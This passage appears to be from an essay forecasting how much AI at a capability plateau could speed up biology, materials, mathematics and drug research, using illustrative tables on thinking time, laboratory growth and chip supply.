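Institutions, unlike the speed at which cells grow, can change. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who only point out that clinical trials take years. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests on people, and how regulators could work differently. Their forecast therefore implies slow progress only if reform is slow. A government that made such reforms early in a plateau would gain much more from it than one that waited, even if both had the same AI.

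### Biology with AI much like today's

In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) asks what would happen to biology if AI's capabilities levelled off because of regulation or a technical plateau. He considers AI with roughly the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as present systems, though it could know more, work faster and more reliably, consider more information at once, and have extra training in something ordinary such as simulated robotics. He excludes AI built on substantially new methods.

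He separates tasks that such AI might speed up 10 or 100 times from those it might speed up only a bit, such as designing novel experiments and understanding concepts. The LabBench results are consistent with this distinction.

A hypothetical project shows how much the difference could matter. Reading, coding and analysis take 30% of the project's time, designing experiments and working out concepts take 20%, and running the experiments takes the other 50%.

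| What AI does | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|
| Analysis 100 times as fast, design 1.5 times as fast | 1.6 times |
| Analysis and design both 100 times as fast | 2.0 times |
| The same, and better design halves the time spent on experiments | 3.9 times |

Designing experiments faster saves only a modest amount of time, but designing better ones saves much more because the laboratory runs fewer uninformative experiments. An AI that designed experiments quickly but badly could even slow the project down by keeping the laboratory busy with useless work.

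TsviBT's AI might fall short of human level because of these weaknesses. Biology could gain roughly what the first row of the table shows if AI plateaus at today's mix of abilities, and what the last row shows if AI plateaus at the level of good scientists. Even the gain in the first row is well above what scientists reported in the survey Hall describes.

### Three fields over ten years

The elapsed-time formula shows how much a forecast depends on the field. The next table illustrates this with invented shares, because nobody has measured how much of the time in these fields is spent on thinking that other work has to wait for. It assumes that AI thinks 100 times as fast as people and that everything else takes as long as it does now. Each cell gives the share of time spent on thinking and how many years of progress at today's pace would fit into ten years.

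| Field | Low share | Middle share | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90%: 92 years | 95%: 168 years | 99%: 503 years |
| Materials | 30%: 14 years | 50%: 20 years | 70%: 33 years |
| Drug development | 10%: 11 years | 20%: 12 years | 40%: 17 years |

As with Duraisamy's guesses, the choice of share matters most in mathematics, where the highest figure is more than five times the lowest. For drugs, quadrupling the share raises the figure by only about half. If AI thought 1,000 times as fast as people, the middle figure would rise from 168 years to 196 for mathematics but stay at 12 for drugs.

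Amodei's forecast that biology will advance ten times as fast requires AI to do more than think 100 times as fast. Faster thinking alone would produce that speedup only if thinking took up 91% of research time, which is implausible because biologists often have to wait for slow processes such as aging in mice. AI would also have to reduce the waiting, by choosing better experiments, replacing some with calculation, or inventing tools that give answers sooner.

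The following table uses the middle shares and lets AI shorten the rest of the work too.

| Field | Rest of the work unchanged | Cut by half | Cut by nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 168 years | 290 years | 690 years |
| Materials | 20 years | 39 years | 182 years |
| Drug development | 12 years | 25 years | 122 years |

With the largest cut, even drug development makes more than a century of progress in a decade. That cut seems possible for some materials, since robots can do most of the handling and algorithms can reduce the number of tests. It is hard to imagine for drugs in general, because a trial with two years of follow-up would have to produce results in about ten weeks. Halving the time seems more realistic, especially if AI designed drugs with larger effects and regulators reviewed them faster.

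A drug that takes ten years to develop today would take eight with faster thinking alone, or four if the rest of the work also took half as long. At the eight-year pace, developers could finish only one generation of drugs during the plateau, but at the four-year pace they could finish two and use what they learned from the first to design the second.

These figures leave out the gain from running more projects at once, for which the world would need more laboratories, factories and trial sites.

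### When laboratories start to multiply

AI could also help build what research lacks. Amodei expects outside limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he thinks AI will get around more of them over time, for example by building tools that collect new data. If so, fields that consist mostly of thinking would jump ahead when human-level AI arrived, and fields that need equipment would speed up later, as fast as people and robots could build it.

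In the next illustration, about materials research, thinking takes up half the research time, so plentiful AI doubles the pace almost at once. New laboratories take two years to open, and the number of experiments then doubles at regular intervals. The last two columns assume that problems get harder as quickly as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips.

| Experiments double every | Progress in ten years if problems stay equally hard | Progress if problems get harder | Final pace if problems get harder |
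|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 years | 13 years | 0.8 times today's |
| 10 years | 25 years | 15 years | 1.3 times |
| 5 years | 33 years | 17 years | 1.9 times |
| 2 years | 91 years | 29 years | 4.5 times |
| 1 year | 740 years | 58 years | 10 times |

Without new laboratories, research starts at twice today's pace but slows as problems get harder. It drops below today's pace after about seven years and makes only three extra years of progress over the decade. If the number of experiments doubles every two years, progress is still accelerating when the decade ends.

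The building phase matters soonest in the fields that AI helps least at first, because it adds more to the pace than the early jump did once the supply of experiments has grown by a larger factor than the jump. In materials, this takes one doubling, which happens four years into the plateau if experiments double every two years. Drug development gets only a 1.25-fold jump in the middle case, so growth would overtake it about eight months after the first new capacity opened. Mathematics gets a 17-fold jump, and whatever it still lacked, such as people to check and explain proofs, would need about ten years to grow as much.

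Drug development may not be able to grow like this. Companies can build more laboratories, but the number of patients is limited, and trials for rare diseases already compete for the same few people. Adding trial sites also would not shorten the time each patient must be followed. Growth would help most with early research on cells and with diseases that have many patients.

How soon the number of experiments could double depends on how quickly industry can expand. The world economy grows by about 3% a year and doubles in a little over twenty years, far too slowly to double the number of experiments within a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably lead to explosive industrial expansion, which would require machines that can do most of the work of making more machines.

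Construction time also limits how fast automated factories can multiply. Suppose these factories produce equipment worth half their own cost each year, and their owners use all of it to build more factories. If new factories opened immediately, capacity would double every 1.4 years. If each one took two years to build, capacity would double every 2.4 years. If AI planned the work better and cut construction to one year, it would double every 2.0 years. Better planning would therefore also speed up the building phase, but only by reducing delays between ordering a factory and opening it.

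Research would get only part of this new capacity, because people would also want houses, hospitals and consumer goods. Laboratories cost little compared with the whole economy, so governments could let research grow faster than everything else for several years. Permits, power connections and scarce parts could still delay construction. Chip factories now take more than three years to build, which suggests that two-year doublings would be fast but not absurd late in a ten-year plateau. One-year doublings would need a large advance in robotics.

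### How faster progress could end the plateau

Factories make computer chips too, and AI developers would want many of them for larger training runs and more experiments.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more thinking it takes to improve AI models faster without extra chips. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Training compute is not growing any faster, so she infers that software must be improving two to three times as fast. Assuming that thinking and computing for experiments have equal weight, researchers would have to do four to nine times as much thinking. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

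Her estimate is very uncertain. But if AI really is making software improve more than twice as fast, that would be hard to reconcile with a σ as low as 0.5, because with equal weights a fixed supply of experiments would then cap the gain at a factor of two. Kapoor and colleagues found in their first tests that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

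Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A plateau could begin only if something broke that trend. If a chip shortage broke it, with no new chips and with σ at zero and r at 1 as before, the decade would bring 1.1 years of progress, or about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

If chip factories expanded on the same schedule as the materials laboratories, they would take two years to build, and chip supply would then double at a steady rate. Doubling every five years would give AI 1.7 years of progress, or about 24 points. Doubling every two years would give it 2.8 years, or about 40 points, which is nearly as much as the gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. A gain that large would very likely take the best systems beyond human level. So the building boom that gives materials research 29 years of progress in ten would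 probably also end a plateau caused by scarce chips. These figures exclude any improvement in the chips themselves, which better materials might bring.

Faster experiments would also weaken other limits on AI. Thousands of automated laboratories would make it cheaper to train AI to choose experiments, and would provide more measurements from which AI might form new concepts. If the abstraction barrier or the evaluation problem were holding AI at human level, each new laboratory would make that obstacle a little easier to overcome.

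A government could try to avoid this by limiting AI chips while letting the rest of industry expand. Better materials and manufacturing would still make advanced chips easier to produce, including for people who wanted to break the rules. Inspectors would have to keep up with a much larger industry, and the limit would have to leave enough computing power for the AI scientists and robots that were producing the boom.

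Some people hope to use such a period to make humans more intelligent. TsviBT is especially interested in whether AI could speed up research on raising the intelligence of adults and on using genetics to have children with chosen traits. Children born that way during a ten-year plateau would be too young to do research before it ended. A treatment for adults could matter sooner, but it would need trials on people, which are among the hardest experiments to speed up.
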